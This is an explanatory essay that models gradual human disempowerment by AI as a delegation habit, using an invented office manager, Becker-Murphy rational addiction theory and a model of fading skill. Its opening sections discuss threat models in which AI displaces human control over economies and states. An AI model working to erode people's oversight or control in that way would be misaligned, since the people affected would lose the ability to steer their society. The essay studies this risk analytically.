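# Gradual human disempowerment modelled as a habit of delegating to AI

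## What is the worry, and how can economics describe it?

Gradual disempowerment is a loss of human influence over society through many small handovers to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the concept as a contrast to the sudden takeover described in most writing on AI risk. People, firms and governments delegate to AI systems, letting them do tasks and make decisions that they would otherwise handle themselves, usually because the result is better or cheaper. The worry is that these choices could together leave people unable to steer the society they live in, and that there may be no moment at which anyone would think of resisting. Economists have long studied similar choices as habit and addiction, where doing something today makes a person more inclined to do it tomorrow.

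### One person's handovers

Ruth, an invented office manager in an American town, gradually delegates more to the AI assistant on her phone, each time for a good reason. In January she lets it pick her route to work because it has data on roadworks that she lacks. In March she starts giving it the awkward emails. By May it monitors her bank account and has found her a cheaper insurance policy and two forgotten subscriptions. In August she gets a lab result she can't read, and because her doctor has no appointment for three weeks, she asks the assistant what the numbers mean. In October her ballot has eleven judges and a bond measure on it, so she asks the assistant how someone with her views should vote and copies out the list.

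Most of these steps have real-life counterparts, though some are more common than others. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, starts at the same point as Ruth, with a driver who asks for directions, finds them usually right and stops checking. A year later the driver cannot reconstruct the route alone. This example is an illustration, not data. Consumers in CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* say that agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, simplify their lives and save them money. Bisaha (2026), in *AI agents can save you money*, notes that users who want the most from an agent must give up more of their privacy.

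People already commonly ask AI about health. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found that about as many adults turn to AI for health information as to social media, and that many of them do so because of the cost of care or difficulty getting it. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam and two colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly everyone who uses chatbots for health says the information is helpful, but a wrong answer can seem helpful too.

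What Ruth does in October is much rarer. In a survey of 5,273 US adults that month, Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that only 8% were using chatbots for election information, although about half of adults use chatbots for something. Most of the 8% wanted information about candidates or issues, which involves less delegation than copying out a list.

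*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with the chatbot Claude, grades how much users delegate to AI. Near the bottom of the scale is a user who asks "should I send this now?" but keeps the final say. At the top is one who outsources many decisions and actions across different areas of life. Reliance is rated separately, from people who function normally without AI to people who struggle and feel distress when it is unavailable. Ruth has moved far up the first scale, but her story so far doesn't show where she is on the second. Much of the argument depends on whether the two rise together.

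### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a larger problem than Ruth's. Economies, states and cultures today produce outcomes that people broadly want, they argue, but nothing guarantees that this will last. Two kinds of human control have sustained it. People exert explicit control when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicit control because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. An army and a company, for example, both have to keep their people fed and willing enough to do their jobs. If AI can supply the labour and the thought, both kinds of control weaken. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. Problems also spread between systems, since money buys political influence and politics sets the rules for making money. If enough systems drift away from what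 people want at the same time, people could lose the power to command resources or affect outcomes at all, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe.

Ruth enters this argument as a consumer. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, according to the paper, so firms have had strong reason to make what people want. That reason weakens when AI systems choose products for people. Network effects, by which a service becomes more useful as more people join it, make these systems harder to avoid.

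A company that keeps its human staff while rivals switch to cheaper AI loses business, so managers may replace people even if they dislike the result. The share of income that goes to workers then falls, and so does demand, because people who earn less have less to spend. In a milder version, the staff keep their jobs but AI shapes their decisions. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes a recruiter who reviews a shortlist and a procurement director who sees a ranked list of suppliers. Both still approve the final choice, but an AI system has already filtered the options and set the default. The article also cites OECD figures showing that 8.7% of firms used AI in 2023 and 20.2% in 2025.

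For states, the argument is about taxes and force. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive and at least grudgingly willing to pay. One that relies on human police and soldiers has to consider that they might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue, as a warning of what happens when a government depends less on its taxpayers. A government that taxed a few AI companies and automated its security forces would be in a similar position.

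Habit explains some of these parts better than others. It can plausibly explain why Ruth stops comparing insurance policies, and perhaps why the recruiter stops reading past the top five names. It explains much less about a firm that sheds staff to survive, or a treasury that finds an easier source of revenue. So if research found that nobody gets hooked on AI, that would rule out one route to disempowerment but would not affect the labour and tax arguments.

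The end point can also be relative disempowerment, where people may keep getting richer while their share of influence shrinks, or absolute disempowerment, where they can no longer secure even their basic needs. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that the loss would matter even if AI always acted in humanity's best interests. Krook compares it to conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for an adult who cannot. Krook assumes that no reward can make up for lost autonomy, so a reader who would accept some guardianship in return for better health will find the prospect less alarming.

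The argument moved quickly from a preprint into wider discussion. A peer-reviewed version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. By October 2026, CBS News had explained the argument to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, which also covered that season's new consumer assistants.

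### The economic ideas

Economists would describe Ruth's year with seven ideas, and one invented set of numbers covers most of them.

*Marginal benefit* is the gain from one more unit of something, given how much a person already has. Ruth decides whether to hand over one more email to AI, not whether AI is good for her life. Handing it over saves her ten minutes but risks a clumsy phrase. In economics, a habit forms when past use raises the marginal benefit of present use. By summer, the assistant has a record of her tone and she is out of practice, so she gains more from handing over the same email than she did in March.

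She saves the ten minutes today, while any harm from lost practice comes later. How she weighs the two depends on her *discount rate*, σ, which is how quickly her concern for future payoffs falls with delay. She gives a payoff t years away the weight e^(−σt). If σ is 0.05, she treats a $100 loss ten years from now like a $61 loss today, and if σ is 0.5, like a 67-cent loss. A high discount rate means she is impatient, which isn't necessarily a mistake.

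A *stock* is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the water in a bath. A *flow* is the rate at which something adds to or drains a stock, such as the water coming from the tap each minute. Ruth's habit is a stock. Suppose we measure it in points. Each month, her delegation adds some points and a fifth of the total fades. Her skill at doing things without AI is another stock, and practice adds to it. Oberman treats reliance on an adviser in the same way, as a stock that grows with use and fades with disuse, and compares it to the habit stock in the 1988 model of rational addiction by the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy. In that model, even a consumer who plans ahead can form a strong habit.

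A *steady state* is a level that, once reached, does not change. If Ruth adds 6 points every month, her habit settles at 30, because a fifth of 30 is 6 and the points she adds replace those that fade. This level is stable because her habit moves back toward it from above or below. If it starts at 40, it loses 8 points and gains 6, which takes it down to 38, while from 20 it rises to 22.

If the habit reinforces itself, Ruth might delegate little below 30 points, adding 3 a month, and a lot above 30, adding 9. Her habit then has two stable levels, 15 and 45. If she adds 6 at exactly 30, she stays there, but any small change sends her toward 15 or 45. That makes 30 a *tipping point*, an unstable steady state that separates paths leading to little delegation from paths leading to a lot. Krook uses the term more loosely, for the time when AI has become so capable that deciding for oneself no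 longer makes sense. Ruth's tipping point instead depends on how much she has already delegated, so two people with the same assistant can be on opposite sides of it.

*Hysteresis* is dependence on history, so that removing the cause of a change does not reverse the change. Suppose Ruth is resting at 15 when she breaks her wrist, and for a month she dictates everything to the assistant. That adds 20 points and takes her to 32. After the wrist heals, she climbs to 45 instead of drifting back to 15. Hysteresis is weaker than irreversibility, though. Two months without any AI would bring her from 45 to 36 and then to just under 29, below the tipping point, and her old habits would then return by themselves. It is harder to say whether people like Ruth, or a whole society, could manage those two months.

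An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people other than the person choosing. Suppose Ruth and most of her neighbours let AI assistants do their banking, so the bank closes its counter in town. The man next door, who has never used AI, now has to drive forty minutes to speak to a clerk. Ruth and the others didn't take the cost of his petrol into account when they signed up.

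### Four links

For habits like Ruth's to end in a lasting loss of human control, four things must all be true.

1. Use breeds use: delegating today makes a person more inclined to delegate tomorrow.
2. Use erodes the ability to do without: unaided skill falls, or never develops.
3. Individual dependence spreads through a population.
4. Widespread dependence removes human control for good.

Subramanyam Sahoo has drawn a similar chain, which *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* summarises as running from human inefficiency to deeper delegation, then to withered human capacity, and finally to resistance that becomes increasingly impossible. That summary has no separate step for the passage from one person to a population. It needs one because a million people can each have a weak habit without tipping society into dependence, and a society can come to depend on AI through firms and public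 offices even while most of its members could cope without it.

Interviews and surveys give some early support to the claims about use and skill. Young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) distinguished using AI for efficiency from letting it do their thinking, whether in learning, making decisions or handling emotions. Dependent participants described asking the AI before they had thought about a solution, and feeling that their abilities were fading. These are self-reports, however, and people can misjudge their own skills in either direction.

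About half of US adults use chatbots, according to a February 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, but that figure doesn't measure how many would be unable to manage without them. People can also lose a skill to a tool without losing political power, as happened with long division once nearly everyone owned a calculator.

The claim that people could permanently lose control matters most to the argument and has the least evidence behind it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a good test, which is whether people can reverse a delegation in practice. A nominal right to withdraw it is little evidence that they can. For example, a hospital may have full legal authority over the system that schedules its operating theatres, and physical access to the off switch, but not dare to use either because nobody on the staff can draw up the schedule by hand. The paper adds that none of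 this is inevitable, since independent fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions all make it easier to stop delegating.

Habit formation alone is neither harmful nor irrational. A person who practises the piano enjoys it more each year and so practises more, and people worry about this same pattern in AI use. Losing a skill need not be a mistake either. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) distinguishes rational delegation, in which a person keeps the underlying ability or accurately recognises what they have traded away, from "preference inversion". The latter applies only to someone who wants to go on delegating, can no longer do the task to standard alone, and denies or plays down the loss. If Ruth can no longer find her way across town, knows it, and would make the same trade again, the term does not apply to her. An economist would not object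 to her choice as far as her own life goes. The grounds for concern would have to be errors in her forecast of what she was giving up, trouble keeping to her own plans, or harm to other people, such as the man next door.

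## How can a consumer who looks ahead still form a strong habit?

A person who foresees a habit may still choose to form it if she values what she gains along the way more than what she expects to lose. *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) models this choice. Nobody in the model makes a mistake, but of two people who start out almost alike, one can end up abstaining and the other consuming heavily. Economists still disagree about how much of real addiction the model describes, and a standard test of it also gives a positive result for milk, which isn't addictive.

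### From changing tastes to investment

Economists noticed long ago that some tastes grow with use. Alfred Marshall observed that a man who hears more good music will probably come to like it more, and treated this as a change in the man, which the ordinary theory of demand leaves out. In 1970 Robert Pollak brought habits into that theory by letting past consumption shift present tastes, but his consumers are myopic, meaning that they respond to their existing habits without considering how current consumption will affect their future tastes. In their 1973 work on economic growth, Harl Ryder and Geoffrey Heal studied the best plan for someone whose past consumption affects present enjoyment, and introduced the term "adjacent complementarity".

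Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed explaining habits without assuming that tastes change. Their music lover has the same tastes throughout life but builds up "consumption capital", a skill at appreciating music that makes each further hour of listening more rewarding. An hour spent listening at twenty is therefore partly an investment. Heroin has the opposite effect in their account. Each use reduces the user's capacity for euphoria, so the same dose later produces less of it. A user who wants nearly as much euphoria even when it takes more heroin to produce will take more and more heroin while enjoying it less.

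Becker and Murphy kept this capital in their model and worked out how it changes over time. Unstable steady states, the tipping points in Ruth's story, are central to their theory.

### The model

A person consumes two goods: c, which may be habit-forming, and y, which stands for everything else. Her satisfaction, or utility, at each moment is u(y, c, S), where S is her habit stock. The stock follows the same rule as Ruth's:

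change in S = c − δS

Here δ is the rate at which the effects of past use fade. The person chooses her future path of c and y to maximise the sum of u over her life, with future u discounted at the rate σ. She can't spend more than her wealth and earnings allow, and her earnings may depend on S, since a heavy drinker may earn less. The function u itself never changes, which is what economists mean by stable preferences.

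A consumer who looks ahead considers the *full price* of c, which is its money price plus the money value of its future effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that a unit of the good costs $10, each unit of stock does $2 of harm a year, and the stock fades at a rate δ of 0.2. A unit consumed today adds one unit to the stock. If she discounts future harm at the rate σ, the harm from that unit adds up to 2/(σ + δ). With σ at 0.05 that is $8, so the full price is $18. An impatient person with σ at 0.5 counts only $2.86 of harm and faces a full price of $12.86. Each of them consumes up to the point where the marginal benefit of c equals the full price they face.

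If the good has benefits later, she subtracts them from the money price instead. This is how Becker and Murphy separate harmful addictions, where more stock lowers utility and earnings, from beneficial ones, where it raises them. Impatience therefore raises demand for cigarettes, whose costs come later, and lowers demand for jogging, whose benefits come later. Becker and Murphy suggest that this is why drug addicts and alcoholics tend to live for the present, and joggers and religious people for the future.

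### When use breeds use

The harm per unit of stock usually isn't constant, and whether a habit forms depends on how it varies. Once the person has chosen the best y, her payoff at each moment depends only on c and S, and can be written F(c, S). Three second derivatives describe its curvature. F_cc measures how the marginal benefit of c changes as c rises, and is negative because each extra unit adds less. F_SS does the same for the stock, and is negative for a harmful good because each extra unit of stock hurts more than the one before. F_cS measures how much an extra unit of stock raises the marginal benefit of consuming now.

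A habit needs a positive F_cS, but that alone isn't enough for someone who looks ahead. Suppose her stock is one unit higher than it would have been. Consuming today has become more attractive, by F_cS. It has also become more costly, because whatever she adds will do its harm on top of a larger stock. After t years a fraction e^(−δt) of the extra unit remains, and it raises the harm from further stock by −F_SS times that fraction. What she consumes today will have faded by the same fraction, and she discounts the result by e^(−σt). Summed over the whole future, the rise in the full price is −F_SS/(σ + 2δ). (The sum holds her later consumption fixed, which is correct at the borderline where an extra unit of stock leaves her consumption unchanged.) She consumes more if the benefit has risen by more than the price, that is, if

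(σ + 2δ)F_cS > −F_SS

Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if, and only if, this condition for adjacent complementarity holds. It is easier to satisfy when σ is high, because she cares less about the future harm, and when δ is high, because the harm fades sooner. The definition applies to a person and a good together, so the same wine can be addictive for one person and not for another. It covers both good and bad habits, because whether a habit is good or bad depends on the slopes of F, while the condition depends on its curvature.

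### From habit to tipping point

Adjacent complementarity makes use breed use, but the process may still settle down. To find out whether it does, Becker and Murphy assume an endless life, constant prices and an interest rate equal to σ. They replace c in the problem with the change in S plus δS, and solve for the best path. Near a steady state S*, the distance between S and S* changes in proportion to e^(λt), where

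λ = ½[σ − √(σ² + 4B)]

B = δ(σ + δ) + F_SS/F_cc + (σ + 2δ)F_cS/F_cc

If B is positive, then λ is negative, so the distance from the steady state shrinks and the steady state is stable. If B is negative, the distance grows. The first two terms of B are always positive. The last term is negative when F_cS is positive, because F_cc is negative. So a steady state becomes unstable when the complementarity between past and present use is strong enough for the last term to outweigh the first two.

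An invented example shows how much can depend on patience. Three people have identical tastes, with F_cc = −1, F_SS = −0.16, F_cS = 0.35 and δ = 0.2 a year, and differ only in σ. Adjacent complementarity requires the value in the second column to exceed 0.16.

| σ | (σ + 2δ)F_cS | B | Distance from the steady state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.158 | 0.053 | halves in about 3 years |
| 0.2 | 0.210 | 0.030 | halves in about 7 years |
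| 0.5 | 0.315 | −0.015 | doubles in about 22 years |

The most patient of the three consumers narrowly fails the condition and forms no habit, the second forms a habit that settles, and the third has a tipping point. The formula for B also implies that a consumer who didn't discount the future could form a habit but could not have an unstable steady state, as long as F is concave (F_cc × F_SS greater than F_cS²).

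The split between people is easier to see on a graph with the habit stock on the horizontal axis and consumption on the vertical axis. The straight line c = δS shows the consumption that exactly replaces the stock that fades. Above that line the stock grows, and below it the stock shrinks. A curve shows how much the person chooses to consume at each level of stock. It starts below the line, climbs more steeply than the line, crosses it at a stock of 30, then flattens and crosses back at 45. The crossing at 30 is a tipping point like Ruth's, but here people who start below it give up altogether. The curve has to bend to cross the line twice, so complementarity must weaken as the stock grows. If F were exactly quadratic, the curve would be a straight line and could cross only once.

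Few people would then use a strongly addictive good in small amounts for long. Becker and Murphy point to cigarettes and cocaine, which most people either avoid or use a lot, and contrast them with alcohol, where consumption is spread more evenly. That pattern fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because it could also arise if people differed in how much they liked nicotine.

### What the model predicts

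When the price of an addictive good rises permanently, people cut back a little at first. Their stocks then shrink, which makes them want less, so they cut back further. For the middle person in the table, the eventual fall in consumption is exactly twice the immediate one. Even while it lasts, a temporary rise reduces consumption less than a permanent one, because people expect the old price to return and don't want to let the habit lapse.

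A price cut can also move the tipping point. It lifts the curve, so the first crossing shifts left, say from 30 to 25. A person with a stock of 27, who had been on the way to giving up the habit, now moves toward heavy use.

If consumers who look ahead learn that cigarettes will cost more next year, they smoke less today, because they expect to smoke less next year and that makes keeping up the habit now less worthwhile. Pollak's myopic consumers would carry on as before until the price changed. Becker and Murphy treat this difference as a major way to tell the two theories apart.

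The model implies that strong addictions end abruptly. If complementarity is so strong that F is no longer concave, the curve jumps at a critical stock instead of crossing the line smoothly. The best plan is to keep consuming heavily just above that stock and to stop just below it. Tapering off slowly is unattractive because each cigarette now makes later ones harder to give up. The quitter accepts a large short-run loss for a larger gain afterwards.

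Many smokers say that they want to stop but can't. Becker and Murphy compare them to single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, smokers will quit when they find a way to do it that makes the long-term benefits sufficiently exceed the short-term loss. This is the least persuasive part of the theory, and the obvious alternative explanation is that people have trouble keeping to their own plans.

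Stress from a divorce, a lost job or a war can act like Ruth's broken wrist and leave a person addicted after the stress has gone. Such an addict can be very unhappy, but on this theory she would be unhappier without the drug. Becker and Murphy give the example of American soldiers who took up heroin in Vietnam. Most of those addicted to drugs gave them up after coming home, though many did not. The model can explain both groups if they were on different sides of the tipping point, but nobody had measured their stocks, so the example doesn't test the theory.

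### Cigarettes and milk

Becker and Murphy had some evidence that smokers think about the future. By 1975, eleven years after the US Surgeon General's report on smoking and health, cigarette consumption per head had fallen by an estimated 34%. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by over a third in the same period, although the young are supposed to be impatient. These figures are evidence against complete myopia. They don't show that anyone plans a habit, because people might also give up something they had no habit of using if they learned it was deadly.

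Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman tested the prediction about future prices in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (1994). Using cigarette sales in US states from 1955 to 1985, they found that sales in a given year were lower where the price was higher the next year. Sales also responded almost twice as much to price in the long run as in the short run, as one would expect of a moderately strong habit.

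Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, doubted that smokers could have known next year's prices. Only 8 of the 160 increases in state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996 became law at least a year before they took effect. When they used taxes in place of prices, the effect of next year's tax had the wrong sign over the original period. Sales were also a poor measure of smoking, since people stock up before a tax rises. In California, sales rose from 6.68 packs per person in November 1988 to 8.71 in December, the month before a large tax increase.

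Gruber and Köszegi therefore looked at the months between the passing of a tax increase and the date it took effect. To measure smoking itself, they used birth certificates, which from 1989 recorded how much most American mothers smoked. Women smoked less once an increase had become law, even before it took effect. An announced increase worth 10% of the price was associated with a fall in smoking of about 1.8%. Women who have just given birth aren't typical smokers, but this is much better evidence that some smokers look ahead. Gruber and Köszegi stress that it doesn't show that smokers carry out their plans, because people with poor self-control can also respond to a future price.

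The older method can also mistake steady consumption for rational addiction. Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied it to ordinary groceries and found that milk, eggs and oranges appeared to be rationally addictive, milk more so than cigarettes. The method estimates how consumption this year depends on price and on consumption last year and next year, and a positive link to both years counts as a sign of rational addiction. But families buy about as much milk one year as the next, so consumption in the neighbouring years is a good guide to this year's whether or not milk is addictive. In simulations, Auld and Grootendorst found that false positives were likely whenever consumption changed slowly, or when even a small part of the variation in price was a response to demand. They concluded that researchers using yearly totals and similar series will often be unable to tell rational addiction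 from mere persistence.

Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, went back to the same Canadian data with a different equation. They left out next year's consumption and put in next year's price. A mere creature of routine has no reason to react to a price that isn't yet in force. They estimated these effects on this year's consumption:

| Good | Last year's consumption | Next year's price |
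|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 | −0.140 |
| Milk | 0.772 | 0.285 |
| Eggs | 0.832 | 0.021 |
| Oranges | 0.751 | 0.136 |

Consumption of all four goods is highly persistent, but next year's price has a statistically significant effect only for cigarettes. The model can therefore fail a test, as it does for milk. The cigarette result deserves some caution because it comes from a single country's yearly totals, and because Gruber and Köszegi's question about how anyone knows next year's price applies here too.

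### Does the theory explain too much?

In *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (2004), the economist Ole Rogeberg objected that rational addiction theories are impossible to falsify and rest on wildly inaccurate assumptions. Taken literally, they describe a person who decides whether to smoke a cigarette or eat a chocolate bar by consulting a detailed plan for the rest of her life. Rogeberg also lists the patterns of use that economists had derived from these theories, which include rising, falling, stable, shifting, cyclic, random and chaotic use, as well as sudden and gradual quitting. A theory that can reproduce any pattern may describe behaviour without explaining it, and Rogeberg calls the result a "mock explanation".

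The theory's history lends this some support. To account for binges, Becker and Murphy added a second stock, so that an overeater has both a body weight and an "eating capital" that fades faster than weight does. In 1977 Stigler and Becker concluded that a tax on a harmful addictive good would have relatively little effect on addicts' use. In 1988 Becker and Murphy used the same idea of consumption capital to reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that long-run demand for addictive goods tends to respond more to price than demand for other goods does.

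The statistician Andrew Gelman raised the criticism on a blog, and defenders of the theory replied. One commenter argued that perfect foresight is a mathematical convenience and that the theory had led economists to something new, the response to future prices (Gelman, 2009). Gelman agreed that smokers respond to prices but could not imagine the theory as a serious model of smoking. Rogeberg conceded that such theories might predict certain things well, but maintained that they are absurd as explanations of why people are addicted or as guides to how a policy would affect addicts' welfare. Rogeberg wrote that someone might predict how a rubber ball bounces by assuming that it wants to relieve an unpleasant pressure inside, but would learn nothing about the welfare of rubber balls. Rogeberg and Nordberg (2005) had already granted, in *A defence of absurd theories in economics*, that theories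 with false assumptions can be useful for bundling facts together, within strict limits.

The version of the theory with one stock can be proved wrong, because it makes a definite prediction about future prices. The charge that nobody could disprove the theory is fair to the wider family of models, in which an economist can add another stock whenever the first one fails. The objection about welfare is stronger, and economists cannot answer it with tests on prices. Røgeberg (2020) points out in *Addiction Classics* that if addiction is simply a plan that a person is carrying out, government has no more reason to attend to it than to any other purchase. That conclusion depends on the assumption that people foresee the consequences and keep to their plans, and a smoker's response to next month's tax is not enough to establish that assumption.

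Adjacent complementarity has survived these disputes better than perfect foresight has. In *A Theory of Natural Addiction*, Smith and Tasnádi (2007) observe that economists who added uncertainty, weak self-control or emotion to the theory all kept adjacent complementarity in some form. Smith and Tasnádi trace it to the way animals learn which foods are worth seeking out, a process that involves the body's own opioids and that heroin can exploit. A tipping point doesn't require foresight either. With the tastes in the first table, someone who ignored the future completely would consume 0.35 units more for every extra unit of stock, while only 0.2 of that unit fades each year, so her steady state would be unstable too.

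## What changes when the habit is handing decisions to AI?

A person who delegates to AI may delegate more over time because the AI becomes more useful to her or because she gets worse at doing the work herself. Most formal models since 2025 are about the second process. If skill matters less in delegated work than in work a person does herself, lost skill behaves exactly like Becker and Murphy's habit stock and can create a tipping point.

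### Two reasons to delegate more

By summer, Ruth had two reasons to hand over her emails, because the assistant had improved and her own writing had worsened. Suppose that in March an email by the assistant was worth $10 to her and one of her own was worth $9, so she gained $1 by delegating. By summer she gains $4. If only the assistant has changed, its emails are now worth $13 and hers are still worth $9. If only her writing has changed, its emails are still worth $10 and hers are now worth $6. She delegates more in either case, and you couldn't tell which had happened from a log of her use. But when the assistant is down, her emails are worth $9 in the first case and $6 in the second.

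We can call the first a taste habit, though it includes fluency with the tool and personalisation as well as liking, and the second a skill habit. In Becker and Murphy's terms, the taste habit is beneficial and the skill habit is harmful. An impatient person therefore readily gives up practice that would help later, but is also slow to spend evenings learning a tool that would be useful next year.

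There is some evidence that people get better at using AI with practice. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used its chatbot Claude for longer attempted higher-value tasks and got successful responses more often. According to The Decoder, their success rate was about 4 percentage points higher after controls for task, model, use case and country. Practice may explain only part of this difference, because Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded, and people who got poor results early on may have stopped using it.

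Fluency can also be specific to one product. Murray and Häubl (2007) argued in *Explaining Cognitive Lock-In* that repeated use builds automatic behaviours that lock consumers in to a product they already know. Ruth's fluency might keep her with one assistant, whereas losing the skill of writing emails would make her depend on AI in general, because any assistant can write them.

Users describe both processes. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* named chronic use, efficiency and delegation as causes of dependence, and saw loss of ability as part of dependence itself. Some of the chronic use was "acontextual", meaning they turned to chatbots in many settings whether or not it was appropriate. That sounds more like routine, since neither a better assistant nor a lost skill fully explains it.

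### A model of fading skill

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, modelled the skill habit. A worker has unaided skill S and delegates a share u of her work to AI. (S stood for the habit stock in Becker and Murphy's model, but here it stands for skill.) At each moment she produces

(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

The first part is the work she does herself and the second is the work she does with AI. AI contributes α whoever is using it. Her own skill adds βS to the delegated work, and γ measures how quickly the returns fall as she delegates more. Her skill changes over time according to

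change in S = κS̄(1 − u) − κS

Here S̄ is her potential, the skill she would reach with constant practice, and κ is the speed at which she both learns and forgets. If she always delegates a quarter of her work, her skill moves toward three quarters of her potential. With κ at 0.3 a year, the gap between her skill and that level halves every 2.3 years.

The value of β determines who gains most from delegating to AI. If β is 1, a unit of skill is worth as much in delegated work as in work a person does herself. If β is above 1, skill is worth more in delegated work, so experts gain most. A radiologist who can catch the errors in an AI's reasoning might be an example. If β is below 1, novices gain most, because they give up little by not doing the work themselves.

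The case where β is 1 is the easiest to solve, and the reasoning is the same as for the full price of cigarettes. When the worker begins to delegate, she gains α for each unit of work, but she also loses practice, which lowers her skill by κS̄. Each unit of lost skill reduces her output by one unit a year, for a total loss of 1/(σ + κ) after relearning and discounting. She therefore starts delegating once α exceeds κS̄/(σ + κ), which is 0.75 when κ = 0.3, σ = 0.1 and S̄ = 1.

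Beyond that point she chooses

u = [α − κS̄/(σ + κ)]/(2γ)

If she keeps delegating that share, her skill eventually falls by S̄u, and her output changes by u(α − S̄ − γu) compared with never using AI. At her chosen u, this change is negative unless α exceeds (2σ + κ)S̄/(σ + κ), which is 1.25 here. So if α is between 0.75 and 1.25, a worker who knows exactly what will happen still takes up AI and ends up producing less than before. Caosun and Aral call this steady-state loss. The loss comes entirely from discounting, and the range of α that produces it shrinks to nothing as σ approaches 0.

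Suppose α and γ are both 1. The worker delegates an eighth of her work, and her output jumps from 1 to 1.11. As her skill fades, her output drops back to 1 after about seven years and then settles at 0.98. She still gains by her own standards, because her discounted lifetime output is 10.16, compared with 10 without AI.

Caosun and Aral divide all possible cases into five regions. The table gives the boundary values of α when β is 1 and κ, σ and S̄ are as before. It covers two values of γ because a low γ can lead the worker to delegate fully before α reaches 1.25.

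| Region | Long-run output | α if γ = 1 | α if γ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. No delegation | unchanged | below 0.75 | below 0.75 |
| II. Partial delegation | lower | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.75 to 1.05 |
| III. Full delegation | lower | never | 1.05 to 1.15 |
| IV. Partial delegation | higher | 1.25 to 2.75 | never |
| V. Full delegation | higher | above 2.75 | above 1.15 |

Their examples are plumbing for the first region, entry-level financial analysis with AI drafting for the second, customer-service scripts for the third, experienced doctors with diagnostic AI for the fourth, and data entry for the fifth. These are illustrations, since nobody has measured α for any of these jobs. A job can move to another region if an employer changes how people use the tool.

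Caosun and Aral checked β against existing experiments, using ratings of how much judgement each occupation requires. The ratings separated three experiments in which AI helped weaker workers most from two in which it helped stronger workers most. Five experiments aren't many, and they point out that this check doesn't test whether skill erodes over time.

### Who decides how much to delegate?

A worker who chooses for herself never loses lifetime value in this model. She could always refuse AI and collect 10, so her best plan must be worth at least 10. If her output ends up lower, she has accepted that in exchange for higher output in the early years. The argument depends on her foreseeing the loss and keeping to her plan.

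Whether AI leaves the worker better off also depends on her choosing how much to delegate. Suppose α is 0.8, γ and β are 1, and she discounts at 0.1 because she is planning a ten-year career. Left to herself, she would delegate 2.5% of her work. Her manager expects to move on in three years and discounts at 0.33, so he has her delegate 16%. He gets most of the early gain, and she is left with the loss of skill. Her lifetime value is about 9.82, less than the 10 she would have had without AI. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap. At these discount rates, she falls into it whenever α is between about 0.48 and 1.02.

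An impatient manager doesn't always lead the worker into the trap. In Caosun and Aral's example, where β is 1.3, the manager sets delegation at 0.26 when the worker would choose 0.14, and the worker's skill ends up 14% lower than she would have liked. Her lifetime value is still about 10.07, which is less than she could have had but slightly more than she would have had without AI.

A manager who is as patient as the worker can also harm her if she values her skill for reasons that don't matter to the firm. For example, she may want to be able to change jobs or to understand her work. If α, β and γ are all 1, the firm's choice leaves her worse off than having no AI when the value to her of a unit of skill outside the job exceeds about 17% of what that unit produces in the job. Caosun and Aral give the example of a software engineer, who will resist work that erodes her skill if she lives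 in a city with many employers but has much less reason to in a company town.

Firms may have reasons of their own to keep people skilled. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that needs workers to step in when its AI fails. The firm keeps its least skilled workers most involved, because they have the most to learn and it loses little by training them. If workers can move between firms that can't compete on pay, each firm also has to offer jobs that build skill, which benefits the more skilled workers most. These incentives counteract the manager's impatience, but they are weakest where the AI seldom fails and workers have nowhere else to go.

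### Lost skill as a habit stock

Caosun and Aral don't cite Becker and Murphy, but a change of variable turns their model into a special case of the older one. Let D = S̄ − S be the worker's skill deficit, the distance between her potential and her present skill. Substituting it into the equation for skill gives

change in D = κS̄u − κD

This is Becker and Murphy's rule for a habit stock, with κS̄u replacing consumption and her learning speed κ replacing the fade rate δ.

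Her output, written in terms of u and D, is

F = S̄ + [α − (1 − β)S̄]u − γu² − D + (1 − β)uD

The last term contains the habit. An extra unit of deficit raises the marginal benefit of delegating by 1 − β, so F_uD = 1 − β. The deficit enters nowhere as a square, so F_DD = 0. Becker and Murphy's condition for adjacent complementarity then becomes

(σ + 2κ)(1 − β) > 0

Past delegation therefore leads a worker to delegate more if β is below 1. If β is 1, her past makes no difference to how much she delegates. If β is above 1, past delegation reduces later delegation, because a worker who has lost skill gains less from AI and goes back to practising.

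Whether someone has the habit no longer depends on their patience, because each unit of lost skill does the same harm as the one before. Everyone with a β below 1 therefore has the habit to some degree. Patience still affects how strong the habit is and where it leads.

*Stochastic Control of Addiction with State-Dependent Jump Relapse* (2026) explains that Becker–Murphy preferences also include withdrawal, meaning that a person with a large stock suffers if she stops consuming. Similarly, a worker produces S̄ − D when the AI goes down. Later versions of the addiction model add random shocks to the stock and can produce relapses. An illness or a frantic month at work could be a similar shock to a worker's skill.

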